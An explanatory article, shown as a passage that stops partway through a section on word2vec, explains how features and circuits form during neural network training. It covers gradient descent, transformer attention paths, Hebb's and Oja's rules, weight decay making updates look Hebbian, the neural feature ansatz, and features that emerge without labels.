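# How circuits and features form during neural network training, and which pathways come to dominate

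## What are features, circuits and pathways, and how does training change them?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out random, and a training procedure changes them in small steps until the network does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. Engineers write the training procedure, but they don't write the finished weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

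Trained networks nevertheless contain parts with recognisable functions. Image networks have units that respond to curves in one orientation, and language models have components that copy a word from earlier in the text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of such parts in a trained network. Developmental interpretability is the study of how they form, change and settle during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) surveys this field.

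### Weights, activations and the loss

A unit, or neuron, receives several numbers, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it arrives on, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple non-linear function to the sum to get its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the activations of earlier ones. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still vary with the input.

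Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For each weight, gradient descent calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a unit has two inputs and, for simplicity, no ReLU. Both weights are 0.5, and the input activations are 2 and 0, so the output is 1. If the target is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2. The gradient for each weight is the error (output minus target) times the activation at that weight's input. This gives −2 × 2 = −4 for the weight on the active input and −2 × 0 = 0 for the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight changes from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9, and the second stays at 0.5. On the same input, the output is now 1.8 and the loss is 0.72.

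The size of an update thus depends on both the incoming activity and the error. Hebb's rule, an older idea from neuroscience, uses the unit's own output activity instead of the error. In a network with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradients. The gradient of an early weight also includes the product of the later weights along each route from there to the output. If every such route includes a weight of zero, the early weight receives no update from the loss.

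In practice, training averages the gradient over many examples before each step. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) computed each step from 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Many training runs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight that doesn't affect the loss drifts towards zero.

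### Targets made from the data

In supervised training, people supply the right answers, such as the label "dog" for a photograph. In self-supervised training, the right answers come from the data itself.

GPT-style language models learn by predicting the next token. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69.

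Masked prediction hides some of the tokens in a passage, and the network has to predict them from the text on both sides. BERT, an early transformer language model, learned this way. The same method works on images with hidden patches.

A third objective matches two views of an image. The procedure crops or recolours one photograph in two ways, and the loss is low when the network produces similar lists of numbers for both versions. A network that gave the same output for every photograph would also have a low loss, so these methods need a safeguard, such as an extra loss term that pushes the outputs for different photographs apart.

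None of these objectives refers to curves, nouns or plurals. If a network learns to represent them, it is because representing them lowers the loss or is a by-product of something else that lowers it.

### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a way that makes its internal routes easier to follow. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The stream carries the results of earlier layers to later ones but does no computation itself. A final matrix turns the stream into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

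An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. If *x*ⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, the head adds the following vector at position *i*:

*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *W*_O *W*_V *x*ⱼ

The numbers *A*ᵢⱼ form the attention pattern. They lie between 0 and 1, sum to 1 for each *i*, and determine which positions the information comes from. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector at position *i* with a "key" vector at each position up to and including *i*. The matrices *W*_V and *W*_O determine what the head copies and in what form.

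The other main parts are the multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons, which work on one position at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a non-linear function, and adds the result back along a fixed direction. Elhage and colleagues estimate that these neurons account for about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The largest Pythia model has 36 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,440 in total, and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide.

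Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. In the first layer, a head at the position of "Potter" attends to the previous token and adds to the stream a record that this token was "Harry". In the second layer, an induction head at the later "Harry" has a query that matches this record, so it attends to "Potter" and copies it, raising its logit. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in small two-layer models, where it worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens.

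For the simplest transformers one can write out every route exactly. With a single attention layer and no MLP neurons, the logits at position *i* are

*W*_U *W*_E *t*ᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ *A*ʰᵢⱼ *W*_U *W*ʰ_O *W*ʰ_V *W*_E *t*ⱼ

where *t* stands for a token, *W*_E turns tokens into vectors, *W*_U turns vectors into logits, and *h* runs over the heads. The left-hand term is the direct path, which bypasses all the heads and can only capture which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head. The sum is exact, but only because Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP neurons and some smaller components. In a full transformer the non-linear neurons make the contributions of different paths depend on one another.

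### Features, circuits and pathways

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as one neuron's activity or as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs. These neurons respond to curves of a certain radius, each in its own orientation. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation form a curve of positive values with small negative or zero values around it. When the researchers set such weights by hand, they got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

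Some neurons respond to more than one feature. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. A pathway is a route from input to output through particular units and weights, and a circuit is made of one or more pathways. InceptionV1's circuit for detecting dog heads has two main pathways. Over three layers, one set of neurons detects heads that face left, a mirrored set detects heads that face right, and each set inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues noted that parts of a head also influence these later neurons through more direct pathways that bypass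 both sets.

These are working definitions, and researchers differ on them. *Zoom In* called a feature a scalar function of the input, which puts it inside the network, whereas in ordinary speech the feature is the curve in the picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends distinguishing the representation inside the network from what it represents. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and they doubt that neurons, heads or layers are the natural units of a network.

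Circuits raise similar difficulties. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) requires a circuit to be minimal and builds it from whole heads and single MLP neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lets the user choose how fine the parts should be. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not require minimality, because finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable, so several different circuits may describe the same behaviour equally well. It is therefore safer to speak of *a* circuit for a task than of *the* circuit.

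Training changes only the weights. A circuit forms when the weights along its pathways reach values at which the computation works. Elhage and colleagues saw such a change in a one-layer model. For each head, they multiplied the matrices together into one large matrix that gives the effect of attending to any token on the score of every possible next token. They then examined this matrix's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue measures how much the matrix stretches a particular direction, and it is negative if the matrix reverses that direction. In a head with random weights, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common. After training, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if they copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own score. Elhage and colleagues called this strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have positive eigenvalues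 and still lower the scores of some attended tokens.

### Experiments and checkpoints

This research often uses three kinds of measurement. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activity to zero or to an average, to see what changes. Patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, to see whether the output changes accordingly. Attribution estimates how much each component contributes to an output, usually using gradients.

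Applying these methods to a finished model reveals nothing about how it developed. That requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Most developers who publish a model's weights publish only the final ones, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) criticises as too little for many kinds of research. When Biderman and colleagues surveyed the public model families of the time, GPT-Neo had 30 checkpoints available, BLOOM had 8 and OPT had 2.

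The Pythia series, from Biderman and colleagues, has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on a public text collection called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each of these two sets, every size received the same data in the same order, so a difference between a small model and a large one cannot come from the order of the text. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Anyone can also reconstruct which text a model had seen by a given step, which allows experiments on the training itself. For example, Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% or 21% of some runs with most pronouns changed to feminine forms, and gender bias fell on the benchmark they were targeting.

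The Allen Institute for AI took the approach further with its OLMo series. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) made every stage of development public, including the later training that produces a reasoning model.

The checkpoint series differ in how early they start. The earliest available checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 comes after a billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). Pythia's ten early checkpoints all fall within roughly the first billion tokens, so anything that finishes forming in that period is visible only in Pythia. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 Pythia checkpoints, 11 of them from the first 512 steps. *What do Language Models Learn and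 When?* (2026) looked for larger models with closely spaced checkpoints, but the largest it used had 13 billion parameters, so there is little direct evidence on how circuits grow in the biggest commercial models.

### Three meanings of a dominant pathway

A dominant pathway can mean the one with the largest weights, the one active most often, or the one the output depends on most. These properties can differ widely, as a made-up network with three pathways shows. Each pathway receives an input of 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, and the network's output is the sum of the three pathways' outputs.

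| Pathway | Product of its weights | Share of inputs on which it is active | Average change in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| B | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 50% | 1 |

Pathway A has the largest weights, B is active most often, and, on average, the output depends most on C. But on the one input in a thousand that activates A, removing A changes the output by 10, far more than removing C ever does.

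The table gives the product of the weights because a single weight can mislead. Doubling the weight into a ReLU unit that has no other input and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The activity count depends on how large an activation must be to qualify. Measuring dependence requires an experiment, and the result can understate a pathway's role because, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, other pathways may be able to produce the same behaviour.

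In one of their two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues used the weights to score how strongly each second-layer head takes its input from each first-layer head. They also used ablation to estimate how much the loss depends on paths that carry copied information through two heads in succession. Those paths contributed little, which agreed with the weight scores. However, the published diagram of the scores contained an error caused by a bug in a software library. They thought such paths might matter more in larger models.

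## Do units that are active together become more strongly connected?

The well-known neuroscience slogan "cells that fire together, wire together" summarizes an idea from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he suggested that when one brain cell "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" another, some growth process or metabolic change makes the first cell better at exciting the second. Wang and Raj (2017), in *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, credit Hebb with the slogan itself, but it came later and is looser than his proposal, which requires the first cell to help cause the second to fire, not just to be active at the same moment.

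Artificial networks rarely learn by Hebb's rule. Under gradient descent, an update also depends on the error, so two units can be active together thousands of times without the connection between them changing. Gradient descent's updates can still look Hebbian, and weight decay is one cause.

### Hebb's rule and runaway growth

Take a unit with inputs *x*ᵢ, weights *w*ᵢ and output *y* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The usual formula for Hebb's rule is

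Δ*w*ᵢ = η *x*ᵢ *y*

where Δ*w*ᵢ is the change in the weight and η is the learning rate. The product is large when both ends of the connection are strongly active. It contains no target and no measure of error.

In the earlier example, with inputs of 2 and 0, both weights at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the output is 1. The first weight therefore rises by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, to 0.7. The same input now produces an output of 1.4, so the next rise is 0.28. A larger weight produces a larger output, which produces a larger update. Each repetition multiplies the first weight by 1.4, so it reaches about 14.5 after ten repetitions. The second weight stays at 0.5 because its input is 0.

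With varied inputs, the average update is η*Cw*, where *w* is the list of weights and *C* is a matrix of the average product of every pair of inputs. If the inputs average zero, *C* is their covariance matrix. Each step multiplies the part of *w* along an eigenvector of *C* by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest. The weights therefore turn towards that eigenvector while their overall size grows without limit, as the course chapter *Oja's Rule and Principal Component Analysis* explains.

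Melchior and Wiskott (2019) write in *Hebbian-Descent* that an activation function that levels off, such as the sigmoid, reduces the problem. They also point out that if activities are never negative, Hebb's product is never negative either, so the rule cannot learn inhibitory connections. The covariance rule, which Sejnowski and Tesauro proposed in 1989, overcomes this by measuring activities relative to their averages, but its weights can still grow without limit.

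### Oja's correction

In *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer* (1982), Erkki Oja kept the weights finite by dividing them all by the length of the weight vector after each Hebbian step, which returns the length to 1. Because the length is fixed, one connection can grow stronger only if others weaken.

For small steps this division takes a convenient form. If the length was 1 before the step, it is about 1 + η*y*² afterwards, and dividing by that is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − η*y*². Dropping the terms in η² leaves Oja's rule:

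Δ*w*ᵢ = η *y* (*x*ᵢ − *y* *w*ᵢ)

The first term, η*yx*ᵢ, is Hebb's rule. The second, −η*y*²*w*ᵢ, is a kind of weight decay. It shrinks each weight in proportion to its size and to the square of the unit's output, so the decay is stronger when the unit is more active.

The average update is now η(*Cw* − (*w*ᵀ*Cw*)*w*), where *w*ᵀ*Cw* is the average squared output. It is zero only if *w* is zero or is an eigenvector of *C*, meaning that *Cw* is a multiple of *w*. Lecture slides from MIT show that in the eigenvector case, *w* must have length 1. Only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is stable. Near any other eigenvector, a small component of *w* along the stable one grows faster than the decay shrinks it. For inputs that average zero, the stable eigenvector is the first principal component, which gives the weighted combination of inputs with the greatest variance for weights of a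 given length.

Two inputs with mean zero, variance 1 each, and a correlation of 0.8 have a covariance matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The eigenvector that gives the inputs equal weights has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, while the one that gives them opposite weights has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The two weights start at 1 and 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Initially, only the first input drives the output. The second input tends to be active at the same time, so its weight rises from 0 to 0.08 on average in one step. Under the plain Hebbian rule, the weights reach about 1,965 and 1,962 after 50 average steps. Under Oja's rule, they settle at about 0.71 each, where their squares sum to about 1. The output then has a variance of 1.8, which is 90% of the total variance of the two inputs.

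This is a stable form of "fire together, wire together", and the unit learns the direction of greatest variance in its data (the first component) without any labels. The slides from MIT extend the method to further components by removing the first component from the data and applying the rule again to what remains. But the rule finds the direction of greatest variance whether or not that direction is useful for anything.

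### The error signal in gradient descent

In one layer of a network, let *h*ⱼ be the activity of unit *j* in the layer below, and let *z*ᵢ be the weighted sum that unit *i* receives. For one example, gradient descent changes the weight between them by

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = −η δᵢ *h*ⱼ

where the error signal δᵢ is the rate at which the loss would change if *z*ᵢ increased. For the whole layer, the changes form a matrix called an outer product, in which every entry is one unit's error signal times one input activity. Hebb's rule has the same form, but with the activity of unit *i* in the place of −δᵢ.

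When unit *j* is active, the weight from *j* to *i* rises if more activity in unit *i* would lower the loss (δᵢ is negative) and falls if it would raise the loss (δᵢ is positive). If δᵢ is zero, the weight doesn't change, however active both units are. A hidden unit's error signal depends on the units it feeds into, so the same joint activity can strengthen a connection in one network and weaken it in another.

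Melchior and Wiskott describe the relation to Hebb's rule exactly. For a linear output unit with a squared-error loss and a target *t*, the update is

Δ*w*ⱼ = η *h*ⱼ *t* − η *h*ⱼ *y*

The first term is a Hebbian step towards the desired output, and the second subtracts a Hebbian step for the output the network already produces. The difference is the part the network has not yet learned, so the terms cancel when *y* equals *t*.

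For the two correlated inputs, gradient descent can change the weights in the opposite direction from the plain Hebbian rule. Suppose the weights start at Oja's solution of 0.71 each, and the target is the first input minus the second. Both inputs are strongly correlated with the unit's output, so the Hebbian rule would increase both weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent lowers them, on average, to about 0.60 and 0.56. Gradient descent eventually takes them to 1 and −1, a weight vector along the direction in which the inputs vary least.

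In a language model, the error signal at each token's logit is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token came next. Suppose a feature is active in contexts that "Potter" follows 30% of the time. If the model gives "Potter" a probability of 10%, the average update strengthens the connection from the feature to that token. At 30%, the average update is zero, even though the feature and token still occur together just as often. At 50%, the connection weakens. Word co-occurrence therefore affects the weights through prediction errors, and its effect stops when the predictions match the frequencies.

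### Why weight decay makes updates look Hebbian

Weight decay complicates this, because it stops the error signal from vanishing. For example, suppose a single weight has an input of 2 and a target of 3, and the loss is half the squared error. Without decay, the weight settles at 1.5, where the output is exactly 3, so updates stop. If decay also subtracts the learning rate times the weight at each step, which is far stronger than in practice, the weight settles at 1.2, where the output is 2.4 and the error is −0.6. The loss then pushes the weight up by 1.2 (0.6 × 2) times the learning rate at each step, and decay pulls it down by the same amount.

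The weight no longer changes, even though the loss-driven part of the update is positive. Hebb's product is also positive, at 2 × 2.4 = 4.8, so someone who measured only the loss-driven part would conclude that joint activity was strengthening the connection.

Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2026), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, show that this holds for whole layers. Let *G* be the average loss-driven update and γ the strength of the decay. When training has settled, the update and the decay cancel, so *G* = γ*W*, where *W* is the layer's weight matrix. The average Hebbian update is *H* = *WC*, where *C* is again the matrix of average products of the inputs. Multiplying each entry of *G* by the corresponding entry of *H* and adding up the results gives γ times the average squared length of the layer's output before its non-linear function. This sum is positive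 unless that output is always zero, so the loss-driven update points at least partly in the Hebbian direction.

How closely the loss-driven and Hebbian updates agree in direction depends on the inputs. In the two-input example, a settled unit with weights of 1 and 0 would have a loss-driven update in the direction (1, 0) and a Hebbian update in the direction (1, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.78, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. If the inputs were uncorrelated and equally strong, the similarity would be 1.

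The derivation doesn't depend on gradient descent, so any learning rule combined with weight decay has to satisfy the same balance if the weights settle. Koplow and colleagues applied this point to neuroscience, where researchers often take Hebbian changes in the brain as evidence against learning from a global error signal. If decay alone can produce such changes, they are weaker evidence against it than they seem.

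They tested the prediction mainly in small networks. One had two layers of 128 units and learned to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Another, with two hidden layers of 128 units, learned from 20,000 examples to reproduce the outputs of a network with fixed random weights. They also trained a two-layer transformer on a version of this second task. In each case they compared the loss-driven update with the Hebbian update for the same batch of data, usually 256 examples.

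The table gives the average cosine similarity over ten runs, measured at the end of training on the second task. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't use Adam's adaptive step sizes.

| Network and learning rule | No decay | Decay 0.00005 | Decay 0.0005 | Decay 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, SGD | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Small network, Adam | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.66 | weights fell to zero |
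| Small network, random signal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Transformer, SGD | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, Adam | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 | weights fell to zero |
| Transformer, random signal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The updates of SGD and Adam barely resemble Hebb's rule without weight decay, but can match it almost perfectly when decay is strong. The random signal also became more Hebbian as decay increased, even though it came from an untrained network and contained no information about the task. It was not entirely arbitrary, because Koplow and colleagues chose the sign of each random update to push the weights towards a fixed overall size, which helps the signal oppose decay.

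Decay can't explain every result. They also tested direct feedback alignment, which sends the error back to earlier layers through fixed random connections. Its similarity was 0.45 in the small network without any decay, and in the transformer it barely changed with decay, from 0.08 to 0.12.

The loss-driven update can also oppose the Hebbian update. Adding random noise to the weights before each step makes the output fluctuate. When the noise makes the output too large, the loss-driven update lowers it, so high activity tends to coincide with a reduction in the weights. For a linear unit that would fit its target exactly without the noise, the average dot product of the loss-driven and Hebbian updates is −σ²‖*x*‖⁴, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖*x*‖ is the length of the input vector. Because this product is negative, the loss-driven update is anti-Hebbian on average,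 meaning that it tends to weaken connections between active units.

Decay and noise therefore have opposing effects, and the predicted boundary between them is where γ is proportional to σ². Koplow and colleagues found this boundary in the small network on the second task. They had difficulty reproducing it in classification and, in much larger networks, outside the last few layers. The networks with the lowest error on new data were not close to either extreme.

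Noise also limits the main result, because small-batch SGD produces noisy gradients that obscure the balance the derivation assumes. Larger batches gave better alignment. The balance need not be exact, since a bound in the paper guarantees positive alignment as long as the remaining average update is small compared with the decay. In the experiments, alignment often appeared well before the loss had stopped falling.

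### Weights and sensitivity: the neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues compared the weights with the sensitivity of the network's output, rather than with joint activity, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022; a later version appeared in *Science* in 2024). They called their proposal the neural feature ansatz. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution.

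It relates two matrices. One, *W*ᵀ*W*, summarises a layer's weights. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on the connections that leave one input, and the other entries show how similarly two inputs connect to the layer. The other matrix is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

AGOP = (1/*n*) Σₚ *g*ₚ *g*ₚᵀ

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *g*ₚ contains the rate at which the network's output changes with each of the layer's inputs on example *p*. Each diagonal entry of the AGOP is the output's average squared sensitivity to one input. Under the ansatz, *W*ᵀ*W* in a trained network is proportional to the AGOP, or in later versions to some power of it, so the inputs whose changes most affect the output should have the largest weights.

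Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing *W*ᵀ*W*. Both steps reduce the influence of the random start. For four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97.

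Another of these networks learned to detect lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. Both matrices indicated that it relied mainly on pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. The largest weights were on the inputs the network used for its prediction, even though the photographs also showed lips.

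The AGOP is also useful without a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to reweight the inputs of a kernel machine, a model that predicts from the similarity between examples and normally learns no features. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) later reported an average accuracy across 120 tabular datasets of 85.10% with this reweighting and 83.71% without it.

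The theory behind the ansatz is clearest in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear functions. In a chain of three weights, all equal to 2, changing the input by 1 changes the output by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the AGOP is 8² = 64. The square of the first weight is 4, which is the cube root of 64. More generally, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that in a network with *L* linear layers, *W*ᵀ*W* for the first layer equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/*L*.

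The proof requires adjacent layers to be balanced, which for the chain means weights of equal size. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves any initial imbalance. Weight decay shrinks it exponentially, so the relation emerges during training from any starting point. In one experiment with five linear layers and an unbalanced start, the similarity between the two matrices rose from 0.915 to 1.000.

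Non-linear networks can violate the ansatz even when they fit their data perfectly. Tansley and colleagues consider a function that applies ReLU to each of two inputs and adds the results. A network with two hidden units, each connected to one input, can compute it exactly. *W*ᵀ*W* then has zeros off the diagonal, because no hidden unit combines the inputs. The AGOP has nonzero off-diagonal entries, because for a quarter of the data both inputs are positive and affect the output together. No positive power of the AGOP is therefore proportional to *W*ᵀ*W*. Adding a third hidden unit that receives both inputs but has no effect on the output makes the ansatz hold exactly, so whether it holds isn't determined by the function the network computes.

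Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived an alternative from the same balance that makes settled updates look Hebbian. Write the balance as γ*W* = *G* and multiply both sides by *W*ᵀ. The result is

*W*ᵀ*W* = −(1/*n*γ) Σₚ *q*ₚ *h*ₚᵀ

where *h*ₚ is the layer's input activity on example *p* and *q*ₚ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activity. It must hold wherever training with weight decay has settled. Activity is back in the formula, but again multiplied by an error signal.

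They then constructed a case in which the ansatz nearly fails. The network has four inputs and learns the target 0.02*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄. All but about one example in 100,000 are the same, with *x*₁ and *x*₂ equal to 1 and the other two equal to 0. On that common example only *x*₁ and *x*₂ affect the output, so they dominate the average sensitivity. But the rare examples require the network to compute *x*₃*x*₄ with a coefficient 50 times as large, which takes larger weights, so the largest weights after training were on *x*₃ and *x*₄, even though these inputs are almost always 0. The cosine similarity between *W*ᵀ*W* and the AGOP was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the alternative formula.

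This artificial dataset was built to make the two formulas disagree. The alternative also has a weakness for studying how features form. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the weights was poor for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. The ansatz has no such guarantee at the end of training, and *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), which uses it, acknowledges that the similarity is typically high but below 1 and varies with the initial weights, architecture, data and training procedure.

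Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, examined a weaker claim, that the two matrices share eigenvectors even if their eigenvalues are unrelated. Nyström shows mathematically that the matrices can appear to share eigenvectors while the directions inside the layer disagree, because small weights hide the disagreement. In experiments with small non-linear networks, large mismatches from different sources often cancelled in the middle layers. Nyström concludes that alignment depends on the layer and the scale, and that training does not always produce it.

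### Firing and wiring in trained networks

"Fire together, wire together" is therefore a poor description of how gradient descent changes a connection, though it can describe part of the update in a settled network with weight decay. Koplow and colleagues also checked whether Hebbian updates resemble those of gradient descent. They trained the CIFAR-10 network with Oja's rule and with a normalised version of Hebb's rule, and compared those updates with the loss gradient. The average alignment approached zero, and the network trained with Oja's rule classified poorly, so Hebbian updates cannot replace gradient descent even though gradient descent can produce updates that look Hebbian.

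A large positive weight tends to make the two units it connects active together, because a unit's activity is computed from its weighted inputs. So if strongly connected units in a trained model are often active together, that doesn't show whether the shared activity strengthened the connection or the connection caused the shared activity.

The evidence for large language models is limited. The largest networks in which Koplow and colleagues measured Hebbian alignment had 50 million parameters. When they varied the size and the optimiser, some layers became anti-Hebbian on average even with strong weight decay, and they have no theory of when this happens. Weight decay alone therefore doesn't ensure that every layer reaches the balance the argument needs.

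The balance argument is weakest early in training, when weights are changing fast. In ReLU networks, Koplow and colleagues observed a temporary rise in Hebbian alignment near the start, in both the full update and its loss-driven part. The overall size of the weights was falling at the time, so weight growth did not cause the rise. They tentatively attribute it to feature learning. During this phase, individual neurons often kept to Hebbian or anti-Hebbian updates for many steps, so joint activity went with stronger connections in some neurons and weaker ones in others.

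## What features does a network learn without labels?

Gradient descent strengthens a connection when that lowers the loss. In self-supervised training, a network can lower the loss beyond a certain point only by using regularities, which make one part of the data informative about another. If the words in a text were picked independently at random, no model could do better than predicting each word's overall frequency.

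Suppose half of all product reviews are favourable, and the words "I am very" come before "pleased" and "disappointed" equally often. A model that ignores the rest of the review does best by giving each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. But if "pleased" follows 80% of the time in favourable reviews and 20% of the time in unfavourable ones, a model that represents the tone of the review can lower the loss to 0.50.

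Compression has a similar effect. The two inputs in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.8, so a single number can preserve 90% of their variance. For two uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, it can preserve only 50%. A network that has to reproduce its input from a few numbers therefore does best by storing what the inputs have in common.

These arguments don't determine the form of the representation, which could be one neuron or a pattern across thousands. A network with little capacity may also never learn a regularity that would lower the loss only slightly.

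### Early demonstrations, 1996 to 2021

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) described small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns. Training minimised the error in reconstructing each patch plus a penalty for using many patterns at once. Most of the resulting patterns were short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to those that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to.

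This sparseness penalty was important because correlations between pairs of pixels can't produce edge detectors on their own. The principal components of such patches, which Hebbian rules like Oja's can find, are spread over the whole patch. They also look the same for images with scrambled phases, which have the same pairwise correlations but no edges.

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) looked for more complex features by training a nine-layer network to reconstruct single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, again with a sparseness penalty. The best neuron distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". They chose the neuron and its threshold using the test images, which inflates its accuracy, but the best of 100,000 simple linear filters reached only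 74%. When they removed images with detectable faces from the training data, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. The network was also sensitive to cat faces and human bodies.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the text was favourable. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used every unit. The researchers used labels only to find the unit and set the threshold. When they fixed the unit's value while the network generated text, the reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, so the unit also influenced the network's predictions. The network did less well on reviews of businesses, and Radford and colleagues suggested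 that it had not learned about things like hospitality and atmosphere, which rarely come up in product reviews.

DINO trains vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" on different crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found that attention heads in the last layer picked out the outlines of objects. The area shared by the attention and the true object, divided by the total area they cover, was 45.9% for DINO and 27.3% for a similar transformer trained with labels, according to the review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025).

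In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained DINO-family models to find which part of the training produces such features. One of their tests used the features to match corresponding parts of objects in different images. They attribute most of the effect to training the network to match two large, differently placed crops of the same image. Predicting masked patches improved the features only when combined with crop matching. Crop matching may help because the two crops usually show the same object but differ in their pixels, so the network has to represent something closer to the object.

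### Word features from co-occurrence counts

These experiments show that features form without labels, but they don't let us predict which ones will form or in what order. We can now make those predictions for word2vec, a simpler model from 2013, using a close approximation. Word2vec gives every word a vector, called its embedding. Training raises the dot product of the embeddings of words that occur near each other in a text and lowers it for words paired at random.

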